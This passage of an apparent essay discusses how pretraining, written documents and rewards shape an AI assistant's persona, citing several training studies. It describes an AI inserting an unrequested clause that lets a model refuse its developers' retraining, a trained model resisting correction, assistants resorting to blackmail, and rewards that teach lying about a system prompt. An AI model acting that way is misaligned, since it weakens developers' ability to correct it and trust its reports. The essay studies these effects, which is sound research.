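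Minder and colleagues take the opposite view from Hubinger and conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. Varying the share of safety examples in post-training from none to 60% hardly affected their models' choices in the dilemmas. But the advice dataset in *Teaching Claude Why* changed behavior a great deal without any new pretraining. Minder and colleagues could answer that every large corpus already contains thoughtful people giving ethical advice, and that the dataset only selected them. That may be right, but it makes their conclusion hard to test, because people have written about almost every value.

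Hubinger's and Lindsey's views are easier to reconcile, because post-training can outweigh the pretraining corpus where trainers target a trait and cover the situations in which it matters, but have little effect elsewhere. For example, post-training may determine whether an assistant resorts to blackmail, while the corpus may still determine whether it likes autumn.

### Wishes that never reach the model

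If Doyle had secretly planned to reveal Holmes as a Martian, that wouldn't make Holmes a Martian, because no reader could find the plan in the stories. Similarly, a developer's unexpressed wish doesn't make anything true of the assistant's persona. It also can't explain what the assistant says, because it never reaches the model.

An anecdote from Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, shows what can happen when the documents don't match the developer's intentions. Lundqvist wanted to train a model to accept correction by its developers even in extreme cases, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help prepare the documents. Claude added an unrequested clause allowing a model to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent "with its own hands". After training, the model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many of the documents Lundqvist used. The same method did implant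 other surprising beliefs.

This is one person's account, and the clause may not be to blame, since consent to objectionable retraining could simply be harder to instil. If the clause was to blame, Lundqvist was like the mystery writer whose clues accidentally point to the night porter, except that Lundqvist's clause came from the program helping with the writing.

Once the developer's documents state that the Assistant likes autumn, that trait is part of the specification, and there is no gap for the developer's intention to fill. The intention principle therefore applies only to traits that the developer wants but hasn't written down, and that a model could infer from what the developer has written. Refusing to blackmail Kyle is a good candidate, because anyone who read Claude's constitution could tell that Anthropic would want Claude to refuse.

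Even then, it isn't clear that the model infers what Anthropic wants. It may only have learned that AIs like Claude behave decently, and carried this over from one description to another. The stories in *Teaching Claude Why* helped even though many weren't about Claude. Some of the documents stated what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and others stated what Claude is like, but the researchers mainly compared each kind with chats rather than with each other. A more direct test would use documents stating that a developer wanted an assistant that loves winter but ended up with one that loves summer. If the trained assistant preferred winter, the stated intention would have outweighed the stated fact.

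### What a reward conveys

Developers also express what they want by rewarding some replies more than others. A reward is only a number, so it can't state a reason, and a model can earn it only for things it tries. Berglund and colleagues demonstrated this with Pangolin. They asked a small model, under Pangolin's name, for film reviews in English and scored each reply y:

reward(y) = positivity(y) + 10 × German(y)

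Positivity ranges from 0 to 1, and German(y) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. A model that had not been trained on any text about Pangolin wrote increasingly cheerful English reviews and levelled off at a reward of 0.94, never learning that German replies received ten times as much reward. A model trained on 300 paraphrased descriptions of Pangolin, which said that it answers in German, was doing so 88% of the time after 500 training steps.

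The model then learned a broader lesson from the reward than from the descriptions. It tended to answer in German even when the prompt gave it another chatbot's name. Every rewarded reply fitted "Pangolin answers in German" and "always answer in German" equally well, so the rewards did not favour the narrower lesson. Kaplan's speaker has a similar difficulty when he points at a picture of Agnew while thinking of Carnap. His listeners can only go by where he is pointing, just as a model can learn only from what earns the reward.

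Rewards also convey the standards of the person or model that gives them. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing their training examples with the scoring model that Anthropic used to reward Claude's replies. This worked worse than keeping the examples in which the assistant resisted temptation, probably because the scoring model judged such situations poorly and its scores didn't reflect what Anthropic wanted Claude to do about blackmail.

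The circumstances in which a reply is rewarded can clarify what it teaches the model. Training on insecure code normally makes a model broadly malicious, but it doesn't if the user's message expressly asks for insecure code. Developers call this technique *inoculation prompting*. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. In this example, the wording of the request changes what the model learns, because the same code is no longer evidence of malice when the user has asked for it.

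More varied training situations can help even when nobody states the lesson. Kutasov and colleagues added unneeded tools to training conversations and varied the system prompts more, while leaving the users' harmful requests unchanged. The models then improved somewhat faster on the temptations. A model rewarded for declining harmful requests only in plain chats could learn to decline them only there, and adding tools makes that less likely. The new system prompts did add text to the training, but that text didn't have to state what Anthropic wanted.

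Without such variety, rewarding the right outcome can fill a gap in the persona with a trait the developer didn't intend. Suppose a developer wants its assistant to keep a system prompt confidential, and rewards it equally for saying that it doesn't know of one and for saying that it can't discuss it. Both replies keep the prompt confidential, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the first reply would make the assistant more willing to lie in general.
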